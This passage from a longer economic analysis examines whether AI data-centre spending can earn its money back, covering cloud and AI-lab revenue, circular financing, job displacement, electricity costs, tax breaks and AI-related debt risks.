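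At those prices, the dispute over how long chips last would hardly matter. By the method used above, the rack needs to bring in about $1.2 million a year if it lasts six years and $1.7 million a year if it lasts three, and both amounts are small fractions of the advertised rent.

The companies' overall revenue suggests that they earn much less than that. Large technology companies made $245 billion of capital investments in 2024, by Carpinelli's count. To recover all of it within a year, they would have needed roughly $245 billion of extra income in 2025. Revenue at the three largest cloud businesses was about $350 billion in the year to September 2025. If that was 25 percent more than the year before, the increase was $70 billion, or 29 cents for each dollar invested in 2024. Big customers negotiate discounts on the advertised prices, and the companies use many of their servers themselves.

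Cloud revenue has since grown faster. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and Azure's grew by 48 percent. Microsoft's total also includes slower-growing office software, so 40 percent is a reasonable guess for the three businesses' combined growth. That would add $140 billion in revenue, compared with the $404 billion that Melissa Otto of S&P Global estimates companies spent on technology infrastructure in 2025.

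| | Extra yearly revenue per dollar spent |
|---|---|
| Needed if servers last six years | 27 cents |
| Needed if servers last three years | 38 cents |
| Rough result for 2024 spending | 29 cents |
| Rough result for 2025 spending | 35 cents |

On these figures, the companies earn a normal return if their servers last six years but fall short if they last three, so the chip dispute does matter. The comparison is crude because it includes growth in ordinary cloud services and leaves out what Google and Meta earn when AI helps them place advertisements.

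Some AI income may also replace income the companies already had. Google's search revenue grew by 12 percent in the third quarter, down from 19 percent in the first, amid fears that people are asking AI their questions instead. Chittum reports that Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13 percent after it published its results, although its cloud business was booming. But Andy Jassy told investors that Amazon customers who spend more on AI also buy more of its ordinary storage and computing.

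Meta has a harder task because it doesn't rent computing to outsiders, so its own products have to earn the money back. According to Fitzgerald, Meta told investors that its Muse models currently take a lot of computing to run. Meta expects to make them more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year and says they can then be profitable "once the revenue lines are at scale." Outsiders can't yet check its forecasts for costs or sales.

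### Demand from the AI companies' customers

The revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI is the best evidence that people outside the industry will pay for AI. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months, and about 250 had each brought in more than $10 million. Anthropic put its net revenue retention at about 900 percent, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much.

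OpenAI's quarterly revenue was about $10 billion, nearly triple the figure a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026). More than half now comes from businesses.

At the third-quarter rate, the two companies together take in $108 billion a year. Adding this to the cloud companies' revenue would count much of it twice, but it comes from customers who want to use AI, and very little of it existed two years ago.

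Growth is less certain than these figures suggest. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 percent from the second quarter to the third, down from 144 percent the quarter before. A slowdown was inevitable, since even 47 percent a quarter would multiply revenue almost fivefold in a year. OpenAI's figures give investors more reason to worry. In October it put its annualised revenue, a yearly estimate based on recent sales, at about $50 billion. That was $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026).

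One year of spending at the 2026 rate has to bring in about $1 trillion over its first six years, so the cloud companies' $1.8 trillion of signed contracts would cover less than two years of spending. That is still impressive, since the companies expect to win more business in the meantime. But the contracts also include ordinary cloud services and office software, and their value depends on whether the customers can pay what they agreed to.

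Anthropic has committed to spend $121.3 billion on Google's cloud, equal to about a fifth of Alphabet's order backlog. OpenAI has agreed to spend $100 billion with AWS, or about a sixth of AWS's backlog. Whether the cloud companies earn their money back therefore depends partly on whether these two labs earn back theirs.

### The AI companies' losses and commitments

Anthropic is much closer to covering its costs than OpenAI. The table gives each company's adjusted operating margin, which is its operating profit as a percentage of revenue, with the cost of paying staff in shares left out of the profit calculation. Anthropic's figure also leaves out charges for matching its employees' charitable donations.

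| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | about $6.7 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter | $17.0 billion | about $10 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin, second quarter | 19% | −150% |
| Adjusted operating margin, third quarter | 15% | −109% |

金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) reports that OpenAI's adjusted loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, but that it lost less per dollar of revenue. Share-based pay cost it another $2.6 billion. If its revenue keeps growing faster than its costs, OpenAI could eventually break even, but it would first need many billions more from investors.

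Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It blames the loss mainly on $5 billion of computing that it rented at short notice, for much more than it pays under long contracts, and also on $2 billion of charges for the donation programme. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. An optimist can read the extra spending on computing as good news, since a company pays more for computing only if it has more customers than it can serve.

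The long contracts bring a different risk. Anthropic has committed to pay about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. That total excludes another estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

Spread evenly over 20 years, $895 billion would be about $45 billion a year. Anthropic could pay that out of its current revenue, which runs at $68 billion a year, but it would have little left for anything else. If half the total fell due in the first five years, Anthropic would owe about $90 billion a year over that period and could pay it only by growing or raising more money. It has time to grow, since it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, as Beatrice Nolan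 (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

### Why falling free cash flow is hard to interpret

The four hyperscalers can't wait as long for their returns as they could a year ago. Their yearly free cash flow has fallen 70 percent, to about $62 billion. Most of that fall came in the third quarter, since the 12-month figure was still about $151 billion at the end of June. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more cash that quarter than their operations brought in.

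Negative free cash flow doesn't prove that an investment is bad. Suppose every $100 that a company spends on servers brings in $30 a year for the next six years, a total of $180. If the company spends $100 in the first year, $200 in the second and $400 in the third, its cash flow is −$100, −$170 and −$310, although every server will make money. A company that brings in only $10 a year for every $100 spent would look much the same at first, with cash flow of −$100, −$190 and −$370. The difference becomes obvious only when spending stops growing.

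The companies have therefore used up much of their financial cushion before anyone can tell which case applies to them. Amazon and Alphabet still earn large profits from other businesses, so they can survive several disappointing years, but only by borrowing, selling shares or scaling back their plans.

### Suppliers that invest in their own customers

Some of the demand for AI computing comes from *circular financing*, in which a supplier invests in a customer that uses the money to buy the supplier's products. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI lab, and the lab uses it to buy $10 billion of chips that cost $4 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, but it has $4 billion less in the bank and a stake in the lab. If the lab finds paying customers, the stake may be worth far more than $4 billion. If it doesn't, the chipmaker has in effect given the chips away,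 and the sale was a misleading sign of demand.

In February 2026, OpenAI announced $110 billion of new funding, which Storm describes as circular. Amazon promised $50 billion, and Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank promised $30 billion each. Amazon will provide $35 billion of its money only if OpenAI either achieves artificial general intelligence or goes public by the end of 2026. OpenAI agreed to spend $100 billion at Amazon's AWS and to use a large amount of Nvidia's equipment. George Noble, a former fund manager whom Storm quotes, says that Amazon and Nvidia are in effect paying OpenAI to buy their own products.

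Anthropic has similar ties. Its backers include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Fortune (2026), and it rents computing from several of them. These stakes also affect the suppliers' reported results. *Anthropic IPO Preview* notes that Amazon raised the recorded value of its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Amazon can't use this paper gain to pay for servers unless it sells the shares.

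A supplier may have good reasons to finance a customer, just as carmakers lend to people who buy their cars. Such financing is a bigger concern when the customer's own revenue covers less of its spending. Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter nearly matched its operating costs of $17.5 billion, so circular financing now accounts for little of its spending. OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and costs of about $21 billion, even excluding share-based pay, so its customers covered less than half of its costs and investors ultimately have to cover the rest. The objection to circular financing therefore applies much more to the computing that OpenAI rents than to Anthropic's.

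### How Storm's critique has held up

In April 2026, Servaas Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, made the fullest case against the investment. He argued that the labs were running out of cash, that a price war with Chinese rivals was developing, and that software companies and data centres could default on their loans. He also predicted that even without these problems, AI would raise productivity too little to justify the spending.

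His argument about cash has held up poorly in Anthropic's case. He wrote that the company's funds were running out and that it had earned little more than $5 billion in revenue in its whole history. It earned $28.5 billion in the next two full quarters. He also repeated Zitron's estimate, based on how people used Anthropic's programming tool, that the company spent $3 to $20 for each dollar of revenue. In the third quarter, its total operating costs were $1.03 for each dollar of revenue.

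Storm was more accurate about OpenAI, which still loses more than a dollar for every dollar it earns. He reported that OpenAI expected to need $665 billion in cash by 2030 to train and run its models. He thought it might run short during 2026, but so far it has kept finding money.

Price competition has begun, though it has done little damage so far. Anthropic says price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, while its total revenue rose by $5.4 billion. Companies can make up for lower prices if customers use much more AI, but each server must then handle more work to earn the same money. A price war would hurt most if the shortage of computing ended, because companies with idle servers would accept any rent above the cost of electricity.

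Storm's remaining claim, about productivity, is the most important part of his critique. Investors can cover the labs' losses for a few years, but the labs need paying customers to last for decades.

### Whether customers gain enough to keep paying

Many companies have noticed no benefit yet. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. According to Storm, about 80 percent reported that AI had not measurably affected their productivity or employment over the previous three years. That period includes 2023 and 2024, when the tools were far weaker. Executives may also miss a small gain, such as an hour saved each week by a tenth of the staff.

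The executives expected AI to raise productivity more over the next three years, by an average of 1.4 percent. If the whole world economy gained that much, it would produce about $1.6 trillion more a year. If customers kept two-thirds of that gain and paid the rest to AI suppliers, the suppliers would receive roughly $550 billion a year, almost exactly the revenue required after three years of spending at the 2026 rate. That would not cover a fourth year of spending, and the estimate assumes that farms and government offices gain as much as the firms in the survey. The companies can therefore earn back the investment only if customers gain more than these executives expected or households pay for a good part of it.

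AI has improved fastest at programming, and companies have been most willing to pay for it there. Even so, the gains shrink between writing code and releasing a product people use. In research that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise to match.

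Releases may lag partly because people still have to review the code, test it and decide what to build, which takes as long as ever. If so, releases could catch up as companies reorganise or as AI takes over more of the checking. Some of the extra code may also improve existing products without leading to a new release. But if most of the extra code has little value, more powerful tools will not help much.

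The gap matters for investors because many business customers pay for AI by usage, so their bills rise with the amount of code they produce. Their income, however, depends on the software they sell. Anthropic's existing customers could therefore increase their spending ninefold without getting nearly nine times the benefit.

Customers may still be getting a bargain. If a programmer costs a company $200,000 a year and uses $5,000 of AI, the tool pays for itself by saving 2.5 percent of the programmer's time. At $50,000 of AI, it has to save 25 percent. The more customers spend, the more closely they are likely to check what they get. If releases and sales do not rise to match the increase in code, spending by existing customers would probably be the first figure in Anthropic's accounts to weaken.

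## Whether the spending can pay only by replacing workers

Geoffrey Hinton told Bloomberg TV on 31 October 2025 that the obvious way to make money from AI, apart from charging people to use chatbots, was to replace workers with something cheaper. Asked whether the investment could pay off without destroying jobs, he said he believed it could not because, as Ma quotes him, "to make money you're going to have to replace human labor."

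Hinton made a weaker claim in a later discussion with Bernie Sanders at Georgetown University. Fore (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says Bill Gates and Elon Musk are right*, quotes him as saying that selling AI that does workers' jobs much more cheaply would be "one of the main sources of money", which allows for other sources. Hinton also said that AI would create new jobs, though nowhere near as many as it eliminated. He compared forecasting to driving in fog, saying that one can see a year or two ahead but has no idea what will happen in ten years.

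Premise 4 needs the October version. Spelled out, it has three steps:

1. The investment has to bring in a huge income every year.
2. Only the money that employers now spend on wages is large enough to supply it.
3. AI companies can take that money only if employers employ fewer people.

### Where $1 trillion a year could come from

The first step holds as long as the four hyperscalers keep building, because if they spend at the 2026 rate, they would need about $1 trillion a year by the sixth year.

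Comparing $1 trillion with the markets that might supply it tests the second step. Advertisers worldwide spend a little over $1 trillion a year. Businesses outside China spend almost $1.5 trillion on software, according to the analyst Ben Bajarin, whom Fried (2026) quotes in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*. For consumer subscriptions, the table assumes that a billion people, about three times the number who subscribe to Netflix, pay $20 a month. Knowledge work means jobs that consist mainly of handling information, such as law, accounting and programming.

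| Market | Size per year | Share needed to supply $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | a little over $1 trillion | nearly all |
| Business software outside China | almost $1.5 trillion | about two-thirds |
| One billion consumer subscriptions | $240 billion | more than four times the total |
| Knowledge work | more than $30 trillion | about 3% |

AI companies can earn money from several markets at once. If AI brought in income equal to a tenth of all advertising and a fifth of business software, and half a billion people paid for subscriptions, the total would be about $530 billion. That is a little over half of what the companies need, and reaching that total would require great success in all three markets. The income would also have to be new, because Google and Meta already take a large part of the advertising market and need much of that money for their existing businesses. Some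 spending on software also replaces spending on wages, since companies buy accounting software partly so that they need fewer clerks.

The figure for knowledge work comes from Anthropic's plans for its share sale. In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was preparing to tell investors that its *total addressable market* was worth more than $30 trillion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*, defines this term as the yearly revenue a company would have if it won every possible sale. Anthropic reportedly based its estimate on all the work that AI models could do. Alex Brunicki, an investor at Backed VC, told Nolan that for products that do a job from start to finish, the market is "essentially the labor market for that work output." Brunicki, who has no reason to alarm anyone, describes the business much as Hinton does.

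The estimate is very generous. It equals about a quarter of world output, and workers receive only a little over half of world income, so Anthropic would be counting nearly half of what the world's workers earn, including farmers and builders. Fred Hickey, who writes an investment newsletter, called the figure absurd because the whole US economy produces only $32.5 trillion a year. That comparison is a little unfair, since Anthropic also sells abroad. Hinton's argument doesn't depend on the full amount. If knowledge work were worth only $10 trillion, the companies would need 10 percent of it, still a much smaller share than they would need of advertising or software.

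But the 3 percent in the table is too low, because it assumes that AI costs as much as the work it replaces, and few employers would switch at that price. If AI costs half as much, it has to replace $2 trillion of wages to earn $1 trillion, or about 7 percent of the claimed market. At the savings of 80 to 90 percent that Sanders describes, it would have to replace $5 trillion to $10 trillion of wages, or 17 to 33 percent of the market. So if all the revenue came from replacing workers, AI would have to replace more of them after a price war to earn the same amount.

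Customers also have to pay more than data centre owners receive, because AI labs keep some of the money. Computing cost Anthropic $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, a little under half of its revenue (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). If all the income passed through labs with similar costs, customers would have to pay about $2 trillion for data centre owners to receive $1 trillion, which would double every share in the table.

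Anthropic's revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 amounts to only about a tenth of 1 percent of the claimed market over a full year. Its reported goal of nearly $200 billion a year by the end of the decade, which Brunicki thinks serious investors will watch more closely, is still less than 1 percent. A company's revenue can stay far below its claimed market for years. Uber claimed a market of $6 trillion in 2019, and its revenue in 2024 was about $44 billion.

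At this scale, customers can pay for AI without cutting their payrolls. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but Fried reports that they spent less than 0.1 percent of their total expenses on it in the third quarter. Spending ten times as much would cost them about the same as a 3 percent pay rise at a company whose payroll is a third of its expenses.

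The second step has a more serious weakness. It is based only on money people already spend, but AI could also help customers produce more, and they could pay for it out of the increase. If AI made world output 2 percent larger, the extra $2.4 trillion a year would be enough to pay $1 trillion for AI with no fall in total wages. Nobody knows whether AI will raise output that much, but because it might, the argument doesn't show that the spending can pay only by replacing workers.

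### What happens to jobs when a service gets cheaper

The third step fails if customers buy enough of whatever AI makes cheaper. Leaving aside rent and profit, suppose a law firm drafts 100 contracts a month at $1,000 each, and each contract takes a lawyer ten hours at $100 an hour. With AI, a contract takes four hours of a lawyer's time and $100 of computing, so the firm halves its price to $500. The effect on lawyers depends on how many more contracts customers want.

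| | Before AI | Customers buy 50% more | Customers buy three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 100 | 150 | 300 |
| Lawyers' hours | 1,000 | 600 | 1,200 |
| Paid to lawyers | $100,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| Paid to the AI supplier | 0 | $15,000 | $30,000 |
| Customers' total spending | $100,000 | $75,000 | $150,000 |

If customers buy 50 percent more contracts, the firm needs 40 percent fewer hours of work from its lawyers. If they buy three times as many, it needs 20 percent more. The hours stay the same if customers buy two and a half times as many. The AI supplier earns twice as much in the second case as in the first, so it would prefer the outcome that is better for the lawyers.

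Demand won't grow that much for every service. Most people need only one tax return a year, however little it costs, but a small company that could never afford its own software might order a lot of it at half the price. When demand grows too little to keep the lawyers busy, customers save money, $25,000 in the middle column, which they can spend on other things, creating work for other people.

In this example AI *complements* the lawyers, because it does part of the job and makes each of their remaining hours more productive. AI *replaces* them if it does the whole job. Each contract then takes none of their time, so no growth in demand can bring the work back. A tool that complements lawyers can also come to replace them as it improves. If a lawyer's only remaining task is to check the drafts, the job ends when the drafts no longer need checking.

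An employer can also lower its wage bill without employing fewer people. Suppose it pays 100 staff $80,000 each and wants to cut that $8 million bill by a fifth. It can cut 20 jobs, or keep 100 people at an average of $64,000 by shortening their hours or hiring less experienced people as others leave. The AI supplier can collect its fee either way. The job cuts would show up in employment statistics but the second kind of saving might not, although workers as a group lose the same $1.6 million.

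### Whether the amount of work is fixed

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz's *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy* argues that AI will not cause lasting mass unemployment. It says people who expect this commit the *lump-of-labour fallacy*, the mistaken belief that the amount of work is fixed, so any work machines take over is lost to people. It argues that people's wants are not fixed, and that when something gets cheaper they find new things to spend money and effort on. The firm invests in AI companies and stands to lose if fear of unemployment leads to restrictions, but its argument relies mostly on history that anyone can check.

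The total number of jobs can recover after technology replaces workers, and farming is a clear example. About a third of American workers were in farming in the early twentieth century, compared with about 2 percent in 2017. Farm output almost tripled, and workers moved into factories, shops and offices. Similarly, after the spreadsheet arrived, the country lost about a million bookkeeping jobs and gained about 1.5 million jobs for financial analysts. These figures don't show that the bookkeepers became analysts, a job that usually requires a degree.

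The travel agent example is less encouraging than a16z suggests. Travel agencies employ about half as many people as in 2000, though roughly the same share of Americans has a job after adjusting for ageing. The agents who stayed did well, since average weekly pay at travel agencies rose from 87 percent of the private-sector average to 99 percent. But the industry's total wage bill still fell by about 43 percent relative to average private-sector pay. Average pay at agencies may also have risen partly because they cut their lowest-paid staff.

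a16z admits that demand for some things runs out, since few households want a third car. It thinks the demand for thinking is nowhere near its limit and points to robotics, space and biotechnology. That is probably right. But Hinton can agree, because he also expects AI to create new jobs. He differs in thinking that there will be far fewer of them than AI destroys.

The best reason for thinking so, from a reader who commented on the essay, is that tractors still needed people to drive them. Farm workers found other jobs because factories and offices had many tasks that no machine could do. If AI comes to do the new tasks as well, the amount of work could grow without limit and still employ few people. a16z expects automation to move people up to more demanding work, but it doesn't explain what would stop AI from doing that work too. None of its historical examples involves a technology that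 could also learn the new jobs, so they can't settle the question.

This could push down what people earn even if they still have work. If AI can do an hour of a translator's work for $2, a translator can't charge much more than that, except to customers who want a person or for texts that AI handles badly. New translation work doesn't help if AI can do it for $2 too. For now, a shortage of computing keeps the price of AI up and gives companies a reason to save it for their most valuable tasks, which protects some workers. That protection weakens as the hyperscalers build more data centres.

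Another objection is that earlier economies recovered, but took decades to do so. The move out of farming took most of a century, so in many families it was the children of farm workers who took the factory jobs. A programmer who loses a job at 45 can't wait that long. a16z acknowledges that there will be "painful transitions" and supports retraining, but it doesn't estimate how long the transitions might last.

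### What companies tell investors about labour

Anthropic's revenue comes from subscriptions and usage fees. It sells no advertising, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). It therefore earns the same from a given amount of use whether the model helps an employee or takes over the employee's job. Its pricing doesn't require it to favour replacement, although its reported estimate of the market includes the value of everything it might replace.

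In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026) notes that Anthropic's prospectus also lists job displacement as a risk that could become a cost to the company, for example through new laws or a public backlash. Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, wants Anthropic to publish a second document on how its products could harm everyone else. A prospectus exists to inform investors, so it is normal for it to leave out harm to others. Still, the warning shows that Anthropic considers job losses likely enough to disclose to investors, who might sue if it didn't.

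Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects. Those people could plausibly include workers who lose their jobs to its models. But this duty leaves managers a lot of freedom, and it doesn't stop them from selling to an employer that is cutting staff.

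Chakravorti argues that AI's benefits look larger than they are when companies ignore the cost of checking its work. He finds that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI only once and the loss of workers' skills not at all. An employer that saves money by dismissing the people who would have caught AI's mistakes may lose part of the saving to those mistakes. That would make replacing workers a less dependable source of income than Hinton's argument assumes.

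On earnings calls, companies that use AI mention AI that supports workers about eight times as often as AI that substitutes for them, according to a16z. This is weak evidence about jobs, because a tool that helps each employee do twice as much also lets the company do the same work with half as many employees. In the memo that predicted a smaller office workforce at Amazon, Andy Jassy attributed the reduction to "efficiency gains", which could come from either kind of AI.

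### The motive to automate

Premise 4 is too strong as a claim about what is possible, because AI companies could also earn their money from customers who produce and sell more. It is much more convincing as a claim about motive. Wages are by far the largest cost that AI could reduce, and a salesperson can show an employer payroll savings within months, whereas a new product may take years to find buyers. Companies that need $1 trillion a year therefore have a strong reason to develop and sell AI that does whole jobs. Neither this motive nor the size of the investment is enough to predict unemployment, which depends on how much more customers buy and which tasks still need people.

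## Costs and losses for people who did not invest

Premise 5 is that people who never invested in AI will lose if the spending fails. Some also face costs if it succeeds, because data centres compete with everyone else for electricity, memory chips, builders and credit, often with a tax break.

### Electricity bills

A grid needs enough power stations to meet demand in its busiest hour. PJM, which runs the grid for about 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois, holds auctions in which it pays power stations to be available when demand is highest. Every station gets the same price, so extra demand raises the cost of capacity that existing customers already needed.

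Suppose a region needs 100 power stations and pays each one $10 million a year. Data centres raise the need to 105, and the price of every station rises to $15 million. The data centres pay $75 million for their five stations, but everyone else now pays $500 million more for the same 100. Most of the extra money goes to the owners of stations that already existed.

The price in PJM's auction for the year starting June 2025 rose more than ninefold. PJM's independent market monitor calculated that data centres added $23.1 billion to the cost of that auction and the next two, about half the total. Of that, $7.3 billion is for the year that began in June 2026. If households pay 40 percent of it, that comes to about $9 a month for each of the region's roughly 27 million households. The monitor's estimate includes data centres that PJM expected but that had not yet been built.

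Large customers can also make electricity cheaper, because they share the fixed costs of the grid. If a grid costs $1 billion a year and delivers 10 billion kilowatt-hours, customers must pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover it. A data centre that uses another 2 billion kilowatt-hours lowers this to about 9.2 cents if connecting it costs $100 million a year, but raises it to about 10.8 cents if connecting it costs $300 million a year. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found that from 2019 to 2024, prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew faster. But that was before the jump in PJM's prices, when many grids had more spare capacity.

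Virginia has more data centres than any other state. Its legislature's research agency found in 2024 that the centres were paying their full share of costs. It also estimated that meeting the growth in electricity demand could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040, before inflation.

Other customers also take on a risk when a utility builds for a data centre. A utility may recover the cost of a new power line over 40 years, and if the data centre closes after five, the other customers pay the rest. Regulators can prevent much of this. Since 2025, the utility AEP Ohio has made new data centres pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Requests for connections then fell from 30 gigawatts to 13, which suggests that many developers had not been serious. Microsoft promised in January 2026 to pay rates high enough to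 cover the cost of serving its data centres, but such a promise is hard to check where an auction sets one price for everybody.

### Tax exemptions

Most American states exempt data centre equipment from sales tax. In a state with a 6 percent tax, the owner of a data centre with $650 million of servers saves $39 million, and saves a similar amount each time it replaces them. Virginia's exemption cost the state about $1.6 billion in the year to June 2025, or about $180 per resident.

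The state loses less if the data centres would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Virginia's research agency estimated in 2019 that 90 percent of the investment would not have come without the exemption. At that rate, the state would have given up only about $160 million that it could have collected. The share is probably lower now, because developers who are short of electricity have fewer places to choose from.

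Even if each state is right to offer the exemption, the states may lose collectively. A company that wants a data centre somewhere in the United States will usually build it with or without a tax break, so states that outbid one another mainly give away money. Local governments often benefit, because they tax the buildings and equipment and have few new residents to serve. In Loudoun County, Virginia, data centres provide nearly a third of the county's revenue. This may lower property taxes for families there, but families elsewhere in the state share the cost of the exemption without that benefit.

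### Memory chips, builders and credit

Memory for AI chips comes from the same factories as memory for phones and laptops, and each gigabyte takes about three times as much factory capacity. The research firm IDC forecast in February 2026 that the average smartphone price would rise 14 percent that year, to $523. High memory prices encourage manufacturers to build factories, and in earlier cycles the new factories led to gluts and very cheap memory. But a memory factory takes two or three years to build, so people who need a phone now will not benefit.

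Demand from data centres also raises the pay of electricians and other builders. This makes new houses and schools more expensive, but the extra money goes to the workers, so some people who did not invest lose and others gain.

Higher interest rates could affect far more people. The Bank of England thinks the demand for finance may be "contributing to upward pressure on global real interest rates," according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). An extra 0.1 percentage point on a $300,000 mortgage costs about $20 a month. Lagarde (2026), the president of the European Central Bank (ECB), wrote to two members of the European Parliament that the hyperscalers' borrowing had raised their own costs but had not significantly affected government bond yields. Her evidence is mostly about bonds in euros, so it doesn't rule out a small worldwide effect. She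 also expects AI companies to borrow much more in the coming years.

### Three questions about a bubble

A *bubble* is a rise in an asset's price beyond what its future income can reasonably justify, sustained by buyers who expect to sell at an even higher price. People who argue about an AI bubble often mix up three questions: whether share prices are too high, whether companies are building too much, and whether a fall would spread to the rest of the economy.

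A sound company with useful products can still have overpriced shares. Cisco, which makes network equipment, was such a company in 2000. The internet did turn out to need its equipment, but its shares had been so expensive that they took until December 2025 to regain that year's peak.

AI-related shares are expensive by most measures. The Chinese news outlet Yicai reports that the Federal Reserve, in its November 2026 financial stability report, found share prices still high relative to profits. Prices had fallen relative to expected profits over the past year, but only because analysts now expect companies to earn more. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) describes those expectations for AI companies as very ambitious. Ambitious expectations can come true, as Anthropic's revenue shows, so high prices alone don't prove there is a bubble.

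Whether companies are building too much depends on future revenue. Premise 5 depends mainly on whether losses would spread, and that depends on who lent the money, who owns the shares and how much people would cut their spending.

### How much AI companies have borrowed

Published figures for AI debt range from about $300 billion to more than $4 trillion because they count different things.

| Source of estimate | What it counts | Amount |
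|---|---|---|
| Bank of England, November | Hyperscalers' AI-related bonds, all of 2026 | more than $305 billion |
| Bank of England, October | AI debt issued so far in 2026 | about $450 billion |
| Federal Reserve | Debt issued for advanced computing by October 2026 | more than $680 billion |
| Federal Reserve | Debt on the books of seven technology companies in mid-2026 | more than $800 billion |
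| Federal Reserve | The seven companies' leases, contracts and guarantees | about $3 trillion |
| Bank of England, November | Hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments | more than $4 trillion |

The October figure comes from *‘Not everybody always wins’* (Dina, 2026), and the $800 billion from *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (EconoTimes, 2026). Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports the commitments that do not count as debt and says they have grown faster than debt. The Federal Reserve's last two figures total $3.8 trillion, so the two central banks roughly agree.

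Most of the $4 trillion is not borrowed money. A company that contracts to buy chips in 2028 has to pay for them, but it gets the chips in return. The contract becomes a problem if the company no longer needs them. The speed of the borrowing is more worrying than the total. According to Yicai, debt for advanced computing rose from less than 6 percent of bonds issued by financially strong companies outside the financial sector in 2023 to about 31 percent in 2026.

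### Leases, private credit and banks

Much of the borrowing is done by separate companies, each set up for a single project. Suppose such a company borrows $9 billion to build a data centre and leases it to a technology company that can leave after five years. If the tenant leaves during a glut, when the project company still owes $8 billion and the site is worth $5 billion, the lenders lose $3 billion. If the tenant guaranteed the value of the site, its shareholders bear that loss instead. Either way, the loan did not appear among the technology company's debts. The BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026) warns that companies disclose little about such deals and that several lenders may have accepted the same asset as security.

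Chipmakers often guarantee the resale value of chips that secure a loan. The guarantee protects a lender if one borrower fails. But resale values would fall most if demand for new chips collapsed, and the chipmaker would then have to pay on many guarantees while its own sales were falling.

Circular financing spreads losses in a similar way. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, describe an International Monetary Fund (IMF) review of 14 such deals since 2023. The deals provided about $300 billion of investment in shares and $650 billion of debt in exchange for promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue. If a customer in one of these deals fails, its supplier loses both expected sales and the value of its stake in the customer.

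Some of the money comes from *private credit*, meaning loans from investment funds rather than banks. The BIS reports that funds that lend directly to companies have about 15 percent of their portfolios in AI and information technology. If a fifth of those loans defaulted and the funds recovered half the money, they would lose 1.5 percent of their portfolios. They could survive that, but their investors might still rush to withdraw. Some funds for ordinary savers have already had to sell assets to meet withdrawals. A fund that is short of cash stops lending, and its other borrowers are often small and medium-sized companies that have nothing to do with AI.

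In April 2026, Storm called this the beginning of a private credit crisis, pointing out that shares in Blue Owl, a large manager of such funds, had fallen by two thirds. The fall shows that investors expected the business to shrink, but not that the loans had gone bad.

Banks look better able to cope. The Federal Reserve puts the largest American banks' exposure to this sector at close to $1 trillion, including loans to private-credit funds and electricity companies. A 10 percent loss would be about $100 billion, and in the Federal Reserve's 2025 stress test the largest banks stayed above their minimum capital after hypothetical losses of about $550 billion. But an AI crash would probably bring other losses too. In the IMF's test of a severe downturn, banks with 22 percent of the world's banking assets fell below regulatory limits, up from 18 percent a year earlier. The ECB considers euro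 area banks safe from direct losses on AI but vulnerable through their links with investment funds and insurers.

### Pensions and index funds

Many people own AI shares without having chosen them. An index fund buys shares in every company in an index in proportion to the company's value, so someone with $100,000 in an S&P 500 fund has nearly $40,000 in the eight largest companies, all of them heavily invested in AI. If those companies' shares halved in value and nothing else changed, that person would lose almost $20,000.

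Pension funds hold the same shares and also lend through private credit. Scherer criticizes the Trump administration for removing rules that had kept private funds out of workers' retirement accounts. Vamvakidis and Wu add that pension funds and insurers increasingly hold assets that are hard to sell and rely on the same few managers, which means many could try to sell at once. If a state or city pension fund loses money, taxpayers usually have to make up the shortfall, because the government still owes its former employees their pensions.

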